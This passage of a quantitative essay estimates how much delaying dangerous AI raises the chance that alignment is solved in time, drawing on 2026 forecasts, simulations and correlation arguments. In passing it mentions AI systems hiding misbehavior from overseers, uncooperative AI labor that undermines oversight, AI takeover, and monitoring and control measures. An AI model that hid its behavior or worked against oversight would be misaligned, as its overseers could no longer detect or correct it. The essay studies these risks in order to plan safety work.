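The spread also determines how much the first extra year helps if no more follow. With a standard deviation of 8.9 years, each of the first five extra years adds between 4.1 and 4.5 percentage points to the chance that the solution arrives in time. With a standard deviation of 1 year, the first adds 0.13 points, the second 2, the third 14 and the fourth 34. Someone who is confident that the solution will be about four years late should therefore see little value in a one-year pause by itself, but a lot of value in one that makes three more years likely.

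### What the shape of the curves changes

Normal curves put some probability on dates in the past. In the running example, they give a 7% chance that, before today, AI passed the dangerous threshold and an 11% chance that researchers found a sufficient solution. The 7% is plainly wrong, but the 11% is less absurd because a method that would work might already exist without anyone being sure of it.

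Removing only the past threshold dates raises the chance of success from 33% to 35% and the value of a year from 4.0 to 4.2 points. Removing the past solution dates as well lowers the chance of success to 27% and raises the value of a year to 4.7 points. Neither correction changes the value of a year much.

Using a different probability distribution for the dates can greatly change how much a year is worth. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the date follows a bell curve. The distribution puts no probability on the past, rises quickly and then has a long tail of late dates, which seems a better description of how technologies arrive. With the same averages and standard deviations as before, lognormal dates give a 32% chance of success, almost the same as normal dates, but a year is worth about 7 percentage points instead of 4.

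The reason is that a few very late dates pull up the averages. The threshold has a 50% chance of being reached within 5.0 years, although the average is 6, and the solution has a 50% chance of being found within 7.8 years, although the average is 10. Both dates are concentrated in the next decade, so they more often fall close together. Two people could agree on the averages, the standard deviations and the chance of success and still differ by nearly a factor of two on what a year is worth, so the figure of 4.0 points is best read as "a few points".

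Moving probability from the middle of either curve into its tail usually reduces the value of an extra year, because there are fewer near misses in which the solution arrives less than a year too late. If the threshold is 40 years away, researchers will probably have a solution anyway, and if the solution is 40 years away, one more year almost certainly won't be enough.

### How far apart the forecasts of 2026 are

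Published forecasts of advanced AI also have long tails, and they differ by decades. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident.

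In November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

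Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating the trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. One revision this large doesn't prove that a forecast was overconfident, but it is a reason to use a wider spread than forecasters report.

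Others changed their forecasts less. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured progress toward automating AI research, and that people who expect a long wait mostly doubt the step after automation. They think problems such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields might still delay AI that is superhuman at AI research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

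As of late October, the median forecast from about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. The middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, stretching more than twice as far after the median as before it. Between June and October, the median for a "weakly general" system moved earlier, from June 2028 to September 2027. The lower quartile of the October forecast, September 23, 2026, had already passed. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists and the question just hasn't been officially resolved.

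A panel surveyed in April and May expected a much longer wait, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Middle half of the probability |
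|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Not stated |
| Metaculus, October | First weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October | First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

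Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI could take over a great deal before it was cheap enough to meet that definition. A superhuman AI researcher might be dangerous at once, or only after it had built something more capable. None of these events is the threshold in a deadline model, so anyone who uses one of the forecasts for C has to say how much earlier or later than the forecast event the danger comes.

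The forecasts also treat delay differently. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A deadline model needs a forecast made on that assumption, because the model adds any delay afterwards. The other questions don't include this condition. If forecasters already expect regulation to delay AI companies by two years, adding those two years to their median would count them twice.

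80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds none of them especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. This counts somewhat against a median of 2050, though a group can underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right about a much more demanding event decades away.

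The value of a year depends less on the choice of forecast than one might expect. The rough calculation below substitutes three forecasts for C and keeps the solution's lognormal curve, with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 8. The first row fixes the threshold at one year from now, and the other two use lognormal curves fitted to the published quartiles.

| Threshold date | Chance of success | Gain from one full year, in points |
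|---|---|---|
| One year from now, close to the view of Lifland and colleagues | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| First general AI on Metaculus | 34% | 4.6 |
| AGI according to the Forecasting Research Institute panel | 88% | 1.5 |

The chance of success ranges from almost nothing to nearly 90%, but the value of an extra year varies only by a factor of three. People who expect dangerous AI in 2027 and people who expect it around 2050 could both reasonably want an extra year, although the first group needs many more extra years. If the threshold is one year away, the second extra year is worth 6 points and the third is worth 8, which fits Lifland's view that only a slowdown of many years would make the risk very small.

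These figures assume the solution date stays the same whichever forecast is right. That is doubtful, since researchers who must wait until 2050 for advanced systems to study may also take longer to align them. The 0.2% in the first row also depends heavily on the lognormal curve, which makes a solution within a year almost impossible. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation would give a 13% chance of success, mostly from cases in which a solution already exists. The gain from one year would be 2.8 percentage points, nearly the same as before.

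### Worlds in which a year changes nothing

The curves so far assume that researchers will find a solution eventually and that they still have work to do. Either assumption could be false. Let u be the probability that nobody will ever find a sufficient solution, and e the probability that alignment needs no extra work, because the ordinary methods of AI companies are enough. A deadline model applies only to the remaining worlds, so

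chance of success = e + (1 − u − e) × P(M > 0),

value of a small shift = (1 − u − e) × g(0).

The table uses the standing example for the worlds in between.

| Alignment is never solved (u) | No extra work is needed (e) | Chance of success | Value of a year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.4 |

In the last three rows, the chance of success triples from top to bottom, but the value of a year stays the same. A person's overall probability of catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to how much they should value an extra year. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 80% likely because alignment may be impossible can value a year as much as someone who thinks it is 40% likely because alignment may be easy.

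With u at 40%, even a century's delay leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. In those worlds, only a permanent halt below the threshold would help, and a deadline model doesn't cover such a halt because it assumes AI eventually reaches the threshold.

Participants in an online debate about whether slower AI progress makes alignment easier discussed how large u might be. One researcher argued that if people find problems only by trying things and watching what goes wrong, some fatal problems will stay hidden however long they keep trying. He expected people to notice the great majority of problems within minutes or not at all, because noticing a problem depends on having learned to ask the right question, and most adults rarely learn new ones. He therefore assigned a nonzero probability to some problems having no chance of being noticed, just as someone who sees a coin land heads 50 times in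 a row will suspect that both sides are heads.

His opponent replied that extra time is useful under a weaker assumption, that there is some chance that no such hidden problem exists or that researchers will find the last one in the extra time. Given how little anyone knows about how hard alignment is, the opponent argued, that chance shouldn't be negligible. The first researcher answered that it would take a miracle for the number of permanently hidden fatal problems to be exactly zero.

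The chance that every fatal problem comes to light depends on how many there are. If each has a 10% chance of staying hidden, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is 73% for three problems but only 12% for twenty. The debate didn't settle how many fatal problems there are. The problems are also unlikely to be independent, because a better way of looking inside AI systems could reveal many of them at once.

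Another participant accepted that the risk might level off above zero however long people wait, but saw no reason for it to do so within a week or so. The Romans didn't know how malaria spread, but they worked out that it had something to do with bad air. People who lack an explanation after six months may have one after fifty years. He added that the people working on alignment are probably less set in their ways than most adults.

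The two sides were closer than this suggests. The pessimist said that extra time quickly loses its value only when it is spent on trial and error. He believed that researchers could build mathematical tools good enough to find every problem, and that more time would help them do it. In a deadline model, this is a claim about what the research must consist of, and u is close to 1 only if nobody does the theoretical work. An extra year might then be worth almost nothing if spent testing more models, but several points if spent on theory.

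### Two rules for planning

Some people deal with this uncertainty by choosing a date and planning for it. One common rule is to aim for an early percentile of the threshold date instead of the median, because a program that finishes earlier is less likely to be too late. In the standing example, a research program certain to finish in exactly 6 years still has a 50% chance of being too late. One that finishes in 3.3 years has a 25% chance, and one that finishes in 10 months has a 10% chance.

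An illustration from about 2021 shows how demanding the rule can be. It starts with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2036, and uses 2036 as the deadline. Subtracting five years for turning an idea into a working system leaves 2031. Halving the remaining time, because projects usually take longer than planned, moves the target to 2026, which was 5 years away at the time, compared with 30 years for the median.

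The rule helps correct the habit of treating a median as a guaranteed date, but it has two weaknesses as a guide for researchers. First, it ignores whether anyone can meet the deadline. In the standing example with normal curves, the chance of a solution within 10 months is only 13%, and most of that comes from solutions that may already exist. Second, a researcher who drops every longer project gives up the chance that a three-year or five-year project would finish in time. Critics of the illustration raised similar objections. They argued that alignment research is much harder while AI systems are still weak, and that nobody would trust a method written down in 2026 to work on the systems of 2050. They added that young researchers may also achieve more if they spend some years learning first.

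The rule's other weakness is that its choice of percentile doesn't depend on what each year is worth. For a program with a known finishing date, bringing that date forward is worth 10 points per year near the median but only 4.4 points per year near the 10th percentile. The last steps toward an early target therefore add the least safety, and they probably also take the most resources, because work gets harder to compress. A sensible target is the date at which finishing another month earlier would take more resources than the added safety justifies, and that date could be before or after the 10th percentile.

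The other rule is to plan for the worlds in which success is possible. Someone who sees no hope if AI arrives next year might ignore that case and prepare for a later one. One advocate thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but planned around a date about 30 years away. He expected that in more than 80% of the worlds where people succeed, they would first secure more than five extra years.

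Success does go together with late thresholds. With the lognormal curves above, the threshold is 6 years away on average, but 8.9 years away in the futures that turn out well. The solution arrives after an average of 4.9 years in those futures, though, so many of them need no help. A little extra time matters in the near misses, where both dates fall about 5.4 years from now on average, or 6.8 years with the normal curves. That is close to the overall average of 6 years, so there is little reason to plan as if the threshold were much further away.

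The rule carries a more serious danger if most of the successful worlds are ones in which people delayed the threshold. The later date then depends on their efforts, so nobody can count on it while leaving that work to others. The rule's advocate saw this and said that a long planning horizon didn't make the work less urgent. A critic objected to planning around any median, arguing that a 10% chance of a very deadly pandemic doesn't justify ignoring it or assuming that everyone will die tomorrow.

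Mowshowitz has a similar view of the forecasts for 2027. He thinks a plan is bad if it would take past 2027, and also bad if it assumes that everything will be decided that year and has no fallback. A single project is unlikely to pass both tests, but a field could if some researchers work on control measures that a company can use within months while others start on theory that will take five years. In the running example with lognormal dates, the threshold is about as likely to come after those five years as before.

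## Published estimates of whether alignment comes first

Very few people have estimated when alignment might be solved, and even fewer have estimated whether that is likely to happen before dangerous AI arrives.

### A date from a whiteboard

The simplest attempt was in the summer of 2022, when fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a whiteboard. They then tried to do the same for alignment and found that very few of them had ever thought about when it would be solved. The few who gave a date settled on 2037.

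In one research group's simulation, alignment was solved before AGI arrived in 58.73% of runs. The group drew solution dates from a normal distribution centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and AGI dates from the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI.

The two decimal places imply more precision than the estimate has. With a standard deviation of 10 years, moving the center of the curve by one year can change the answer by 4 percentage points, and a handful of people guessed the center. The group also chose the standard deviation and noted that the curve was only for illustration. A commenter objected that the calculation assumes the two dates are independent, which is unlikely.

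The curve gives a 58.73% chance that a solution to alignment comes first if AGI is certain to arrive in early 2039. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was April 2028 in the autumn of 2024 and September 2027 by October 2026. If AGI arrives exactly on the later median, the chance falls to 18%.

Even that estimate is too high, because the curve puts 15% of its probability on dates before late October 2026. If nobody has found a solution yet, that 15% must be removed, which leaves only 2–3%. The table also shows the calculation for the 2024 forecast and for the full spread of the 2026 forecast, using a skewed curve fitted to the 2026 forecast's published quartiles.

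| AGI date | Chance that the solution comes first | The same, with past dates removed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028, as seen in October 2024 | 19% | 9% |
| September 2027, as seen in October 2026 | 18% | 2–3% |
| Whole spread of the October 2026 forecast | 23% | 13% |

The middle column barely changes between 2024 and 2026 because the median moved by only seven months. The last column falls from 9% to 2–3% because two more years passed without a solution. The odds are better in the bottom row because the AGI forecast has a long tail into the 2030s and beyond, when the solution becomes likely. Fixing AGI's arrival at the median date therefore makes the race look worse than the two forecasts together imply. All three rows depend on a few guesses made before ChatGPT existed.

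The group also used its curve to estimate risk. It averaged 24 published estimates of the probability that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, which came to 28.73%, and assumed that a solution found in time would work 90% of the time. If AGI arrives at C and the solution at A, then

risk = 28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × P(A ≤ C)).

If AGI arrives in 2037, there is a 50% chance that alignment has been solved by then, and the risk is 15.8%. If AGI arrives in September 2027, the risk is about 24%, and delaying AGI by a year lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

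The average of 28.73% is hard to interpret. The estimates behind it range from 0.00002% to 90%, and some cover only the years before 2070. Two of the researchers on the list complained that the group had presented a number meant for a much narrower scenario as their general view. The group itself noted that many of the estimates already assume some safety research. Reducing them again for the chance that this research succeeds counts its benefit twice.

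### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask forecasters about the race directly. By November 2025, 212 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* had given a median probability of 1% that the control problem would be solved before weakly general AI arrived. The mean was 4.5%, so a few of them were much more hopeful. The control problem is broader than alignment. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, it also includes other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do, and the site's community isn't hopeful that any of them will arrive in time.

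Metaculus' question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* also stood at 1% in June 2026, for an announcement by the end of June 2027. The curve from 2022 gives a 17% probability of a solution by then, although most of that probability falls on dates already past. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a solution could exist without OpenAI announcing it.

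Under a strict deadline model, the 1% chance of timely control would imply a 99% chance of catastrophe. Metaculus forecasters don't believe that, because they put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. That estimate is somewhat suspect, since the question has only 168 forecasters and nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. But both forecasts could be right, because people might lose control of AI without dying out, or solving the problem late might usually do no great harm.

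Weakly general AI might also arrive well before AI becomes dangerous. The median forecast puts superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of the probability running from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030. If that is the deadline, the solution has a 24% chance of arriving in time under the curve from 2022, or 10% with past dates removed.

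### A race between survey dates

A more elaborate model comes from an entry to an essay contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy asked entrants how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if AGI arrives by 2070. The essay starts from a 2021 report by Carlsmith, which divides the path to such a catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Six steps at 70% each, for example, would give a risk of 12%.

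This method has no dates in it. It can't represent a future in which AI would have caused a catastrophe in 2060 if researchers hadn't solved alignment in 2055. The essay's simulation therefore keeps Carlsmith's steps but adds a length of time to each. Every run has three possible endings:

- an AI that is out of control causes a catastrophe;
- researchers find a solution to alignment so good that the risk of such a catastrophe falls to zero;
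- something else happens first, such as a deadly pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or a catastrophe that people cause deliberately with AI.

The outcome of each run depends on whether alignment or the dangerous capability comes first. Only the dates vary across thousands of runs, while the probability of each step stays at its average value, so any change in the result must come from the dates.

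The dates come from the essay author's 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. On average, respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, and a 9.7% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The median date for the catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for alignment was 2060.

If both dates were fixed at their medians, alignment would always come three to six years too late to prevent anything. When the dates vary, alignment sometimes comes first, and the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe falls from 9.8% in the version without dates to 6.7%. The essay at one point calls this an approximate "30% increase" in the risk, but it is a decrease of about 32%, as the essay's summary says. The decrease overstates the gain in safety because in some runs another disaster happens before AI can cause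 one.

The medians make the race look closer than most respondents thought it was. About 20% of all respondents expected alignment before the catastrophe, compared with 65% of those who thought alignment possible within a century. These figures imply that only about three in ten respondents thought it possible within a century. The median of 2060 presumably excludes everyone who gave no date, although the simulation counts them as believing that alignment will never be solved.

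A solution date that falls after AGI is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, which covers similar questions, expected that an aligned superintelligence would need only a few days to develop a reliable test for misalignment. The survey should therefore ask when people would develop the test if AGI didn't exist yet. Otherwise, some respondents will give a date that assumes the danger has already passed.

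The essay acknowledges other weaknesses in the model. Its author has no particular expertise in survey design, and some of the survey questions were ambiguous. The model also assumes that alignment arrives all at once and that it depends on time, though the real limit might be money or expertise. In an exploratory version, researchers can also prevent catastrophe by developing a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-risk situations. Such a test might persuade governments to ban unsafe systems. Including this possibility greatly reduced the estimated risk from AI, and the author suspects that a plausible model of alignment in several steps could halve it again.

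### Why a year is worth so little in the simulation

In the simulation, the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe also falls by about half if AI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024. The essay converts this to a gain of about 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a good future for each year of delay, but expresses doubt that the model is good enough to support such a conclusion. The arithmetic is roughly right. If the risk halves between the two dates and is 6.7% at some point between them, it falls by 3.4 to 6.7 points in total, or 0.07 to 0.15 points per year.

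In the standing example, where the threshold arrives in 6 years and the solution in 10 on average, a year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, 40 times as much as in the simulation. Most of this difference arises because the standing example treats every late solution as a catastrophe. In the simulation, even if nobody solves alignment in time, AI causes an out-of-control catastrophe in only 9.8% of futures, because at least one of Carlsmith's other steps usually doesn't happen. A year of delay can help only in that tenth of futures.

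The rest comes mainly from averaging over 46 years. In the running example, a 46-year delay would raise the chance of success from 33% to almost 100%, an average of 1.5 percentage points per year. The first years add about 4 points each, and the last ones add almost nothing because a solution has nearly always been found by then.

| Calculation with the dates of the standing example | Value of a year, in points |
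|---|---|
| One year of delay, every late solution is catastrophic | 4.0 |
| Average over 46 years, every late solution is catastrophic | 1.5 |
| One year of delay, 9.8% of late solutions are catastrophic | 0.4 |
| Average over 46 years, 9.8% of late solutions are catastrophic | 0.14 |

Making both changes lowers the standing example to 0.14, close to the simulation's 0.1. The remaining difference is probably due to the respondents who gave no date for alignment, since delay can't help if alignment is never solved.

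The two models mostly agree about the race itself but disagree about f, the probability that losing it is catastrophic. Even if f is only about 10%, the figure of 0.1 is too low an estimate of what one more year is worth now, unless the close finishes are decades away. Most respondents to the 2022 survey thought they were, but the 2026 forecasts make that much harder to believe.

The estimate from the London whiteboard shows the same effect. On its curve, a year is worth 2.6 percentage points if AGI is due in September 2027 and every late solution is catastrophic. In the version that starts from a 28.73% risk and assumes a solution works 90% of the time, a year is worth 0.7 points.

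### Invention or catastrophe as the deadline

Only one respondent to the 2022 survey expected alignment to be solved before the invention of AI, while about 20% expected it to be solved before the catastrophe. Both figures use the same respondents and the same predicted dates for solving alignment, so the difference comes entirely from the number of years respondents expected between the invention and the catastrophe.

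The catastrophe might come well after the threshold date, because a system could, for example, wait for a good opportunity or gain power slowly over several years. Researchers can't safely count on all of that extra time, because a method for aligning new systems might arrive before the catastrophe but too late to stop the system that causes it.

Using the invention of AI as the deadline makes alignment look less likely to come first than it is, while using the catastrophe may have the opposite effect. The Metaculus question about the control problem is too pessimistic in this way because its deadline is weakly general AI. This alone could explain a good part of the gap between its 1% estimate and the more hopeful ones.

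### Judgements of what more time would buy

Most people who argue for delay don't estimate how much each extra year would help. One commenter in an online discussion guessed that ten extra years might raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points, whether from 1% to 26% or from 50% to 75%, because people have done so little work on alignment. That averages 2.5 points per year. He also said it would be a mistake to trust anyone's estimates on this question.

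A gain of 25 percentage points from any starting probability doesn't fit a deadline model very well. With the spread used in the running example, ten extra years would raise a 1% chance of success only to 11%, but a 50% chance to 87%. A pessimist could get the full 25 points only by being considerably more certain about how late the solution will arrive.

The most detailed proposal for a delay of this length is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but the current trajectory doesn't leave enough. The dates in the standing example would support that view, since a ten-year delay raises the chance of success from 33% to 75%. But the delay has to last, and one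 advocate of the plan said that such agreements often break down in war games, so a ten-year agreement might on average produce quite a bit less than ten years of delay.

The same advocate thought the important question was how the likelihood of solving alignment rises with the years of lead time developers spend on it. He and his colleagues were trying to survey the people whose judgement on this they most respected. He expected years or decades of lead time to improve the odds substantially compared with none, but he didn't quantify the improvement.

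Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% misalignment risk under favorable conditions doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of the other conditions.

A recent simulation by EleutherAI, an AI research group, divides the AI labor that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative labor helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative labor makes it harder to oversee. EleutherAI counts a run as good if the uncooperative share stays below 10%, a cut-off it calls somewhat arbitrary. About 35% of the runs meet this standard. Under the group's central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at around 25%.

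The simulation measures time by the growth of AI labor instead of by the calendar. If that growth slows and safety work slows with it, the uncooperative share follows the same path over more years, so the delay doesn't change the outcome. Delay helps only if people do more safety work for each step of AI progress. Under the central assumptions, about three times as much monitoring would bring the uncooperative share below 10%, as would fixing known problems six times as fast.

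EleutherAI also applied its model to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which developers slow AI progress about tenfold and invest about ten times as much in safety. It estimates that together these changes could make detecting and repairing bad behavior about 30 times as productive relative to the pace of AI progress. The slowdown contributes its full factor of ten, but diminishing returns reduce the tenfold investment to a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. By the same rule, developers could triple monitoring relative to AI progress either by slowing that progress to a third of its speed while monitoring work continued as before, or by spending nine times as much on monitoring. These numbers are very rough because EleutherAI had to infer most of the inputs from a fictional scenario.

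## When the two dates move together

The London estimate drew the solution date and the AGI date separately, as if knowing one wouldn't help in guessing the other. The commenter who objected gave several reasons to expect a link. AI might help people develop aligned AI, new ideas about AGI might lead to new approaches in alignment research, and progress in alignment very likely speeds up progress toward AGI. The research group agreed that many such links could exist but said it had assumed independence only to illustrate the method.

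The commenter also mentioned that an AI takeover would make it harder for people to find a solution. This links the dates too, but unlike the other links, it can't change the outcome in a deadline model, because it only delays solutions that were already too late.

### Links between the dates

The correlation is positive if an early threshold tends to come with an early solution, and negative if an early threshold tends to come with a late one.

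| What happens | Threshold | Solution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up both kinds of research | Earlier | Earlier | Positive |
| Researchers find ideas that help both | Earlier | Earlier | Positive |
| Computing power becomes more plentiful for everyone | Earlier | Earlier | Positive |
| Developers move computing power from safety to capabilities | Earlier | Later | Negative |
| Competition speeds up capability research and draws people away from safety | Earlier | Later | Negative |
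| Public alarm slows companies down and brings money to safety research | Later | Earlier | Negative |

Computing power appears twice because uncertainty about the total raises the correlation between the two dates, while uncertainty about how labs will divide it lowers the correlation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* starts with a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the lab moves some of the customers' share to safety research, the solution comes sooner and the threshold date doesn't change. If it takes the computing power from capability research instead, the threshold also comes later.

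AI that speeds up both kinds of research equally doesn't change which one finishes first. Suppose that the threshold is 6 years away and the solution is 10 years away, and that two years from now AI starts to double the speed of all research. Capability research then reaches the threshold in year 4, and safety research finds the solution in year 6, which is two years late instead of four. To finish before the threshold, safety research would have to go more than four times as fast while capability research went only twice as fast.

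*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), however, suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior. One forecaster rated five areas each of safety and capability research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work relies on engineering, and concluded that most capability areas would become ten times faster before safety research did. The forecaster had spent only about a week on the question and was unsure how to weigh the factors. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes the more hopeful argument that trouble with checking AI's work can slow down the automation of capability research too. Companies that want to automate other valuable work will also have good reason to fix the problem.

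### What correlation does to the odds

The correlation, ρ, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two dates move together. If σ_C is the standard deviation of the threshold date and σ_A that of the solution date, and there is no lag, the variance of the margin is

Var(M) = σ_C² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Cσ_A.

In the standing example, the variance of the margin is 16 + 64 − 64ρ, so positive correlation narrows the spread of the margin and negative correlation widens it. The average margin stays at −4 years whatever the correlation. The last column reverses the example, so that the solution is due four years before the threshold instead of after it.

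| Correlation | Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of success | Value of a year, in points | Chance of success if safety is 4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10.6 years | 35% | 3.5 | 65% |
| 0 | 8.9 years | 33% | 4.0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years | 28% | 4.9 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 4.7 years | 20% | 5.9 | 80% |

If safety research is behind, it succeeds only if the solution comes unusually early or the threshold unusually late. Positive correlation lowers the chance of success in this case, because whatever brings the solution forward tends to bring the threshold forward too. If safety research is ahead, positive correlation raises the chance of success, because whatever delays the solution tends to delay the threshold too. So the commenter's objection doesn't show that the London estimate was too high. The estimate put the chance of success above 50%, and accounting for positive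 correlation would probably have raised it. With the much earlier AGI dates that people forecast in 2026, positive correlation would lower the chance of success.

An extra year becomes more valuable as the correlation rises because the spread of the margin shrinks toward the size of the expected gap, and a small shift is worth most when the two are equal. In this example, the margin still has a standard deviation of 4 years at perfect correlation, so the spread never gets too narrow. But if both dates had a standard deviation of 6 years, a correlation of 0.99 would reduce the spread to about 10 months, and an extra year would have almost no effect.

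The table also keeps the forecast for each date the same and changes only the correlation between the dates. If a forecaster discovered a new source of uncertainty that moved both dates by the same number of years, both forecasts would become wider and the dates more correlated, but the margin between them wouldn't change.

Nobody can measure this correlation from past cases, since each event happens only once. But forecasters can work out what correlation they implicitly believe in by asking how far their forecast for the solution date would move if they learned the threshold date. With the spreads in the standing example, moving the solution forecast six months later for each year that the threshold turns out to be later implies a correlation of 0.25, and moving it a full year later implies 0.5.

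### Learning of a late threshold and causing one

If the correlation is 0.5, learning that the threshold is later than expected delays the expected solution date by the same amount, so the average margin stays the same. With a higher correlation, a late threshold is bad news because the expected solution date is delayed by more than the threshold.

| Correlation | Chance of success after learning that the threshold is 3 years away | After learning that it is 9 years away |
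|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 3% |

In the last row, a late threshold is a sign that something is holding back both kinds of research, perhaps that the problems are harder than people thought, so the solution is probably even later. But a law that postpones the threshold doesn't make alignment harder. If it leaves safety research alone, it adds the full length of the delay to the margin in every future, including the bad ones, so the last row is not a reason to build AI faster.

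Even when the two forecasts are correlated, therefore, reaching the threshold a year later is worth as much as finding the safety solution a year sooner. With a correlation of 0.5, each is worth 4.9 points.

### When a delay also delays the solution

Let b be the number of years by which the solution slips for each year of capability delay. If people delay the threshold by d years, the solution comes bd years later, and the new margin is

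(C + d) − (A + bd) − L = M + (1 − b)d.

Finding the solution a year earlier still adds a full year to the margin. A year of delay adds a full year if b is 0, six months if b is 0.5 and nothing if b is 1. In the running example with independent dates, the delay is worth 4.0, 2.0 or 0 points, respectively. Matching one year of safety acceleration takes two years of delay if b is 0.5 and is impossible with any delay if b is 1.

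The correlation of the forecasts doesn't determine b. Suppose both dates depend heavily on how quickly chips improve, so the correlation is high. A shortage of chips would then slow both kinds of research, and b might be close to 1. A limit on the size of training runs would leave safety researchers with the chips and models they already have, and b might be close to 0. The forecasts are equally correlated in both cases, but only the delay from limiting training runs helps much.

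One way to estimate b is to compare the speed of safety research during the delay with its speed near the end. Suppose that safety research needs 10 more years of work at today's speed, and that a better AI system will arrive in 4 years and double that speed. Researchers do 4 years of work before the system arrives and the other 6 years' worth in 3 years, so they find the solution after 7 years. If all AI progress is delayed by a year, they do 5 years of work first and the other 5 years' worth in 2.5 years, so they find it after 7.5 years. The one-year delay postpones the solution by half a year, so b is 0.5.

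More generally, if research would be going k times as fast when the solution arrives as it goes during the delay, then, for a short delay,

b = 1 − 1/k.

| Speed at the end, compared with speed during the delay (k) | b | Time that a one-year delay adds to the margin | Value in the standing example, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 12 months | 4.0 |
| 1.25 times | 0.2 | 9.6 months | 3.2 |
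| 2 times | 0.5 | 6 months | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 5 weeks | 0.4 |
| No useful research is possible during the delay | 1 | None | 0 |

The takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a link of this kind because better AI models make research more productive. During a pause, safety researchers keep their current models but don't get the next ones. As long as they can still do useful work, b stays below 1 and the delay helps. If developers move enough of their resources into safety during the pause, b can be negative.

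This explains some of the disagreement about pausing. People who expect humans to solve alignment at roughly their present speed should think b is small. People who expect AI to do most of the work, and to do it much faster than humans, should think each year of delay today is worth only a few weeks. They can still support a pause at a higher capability level, when researchers would have better AI to work with.

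### How much safety research needs better models

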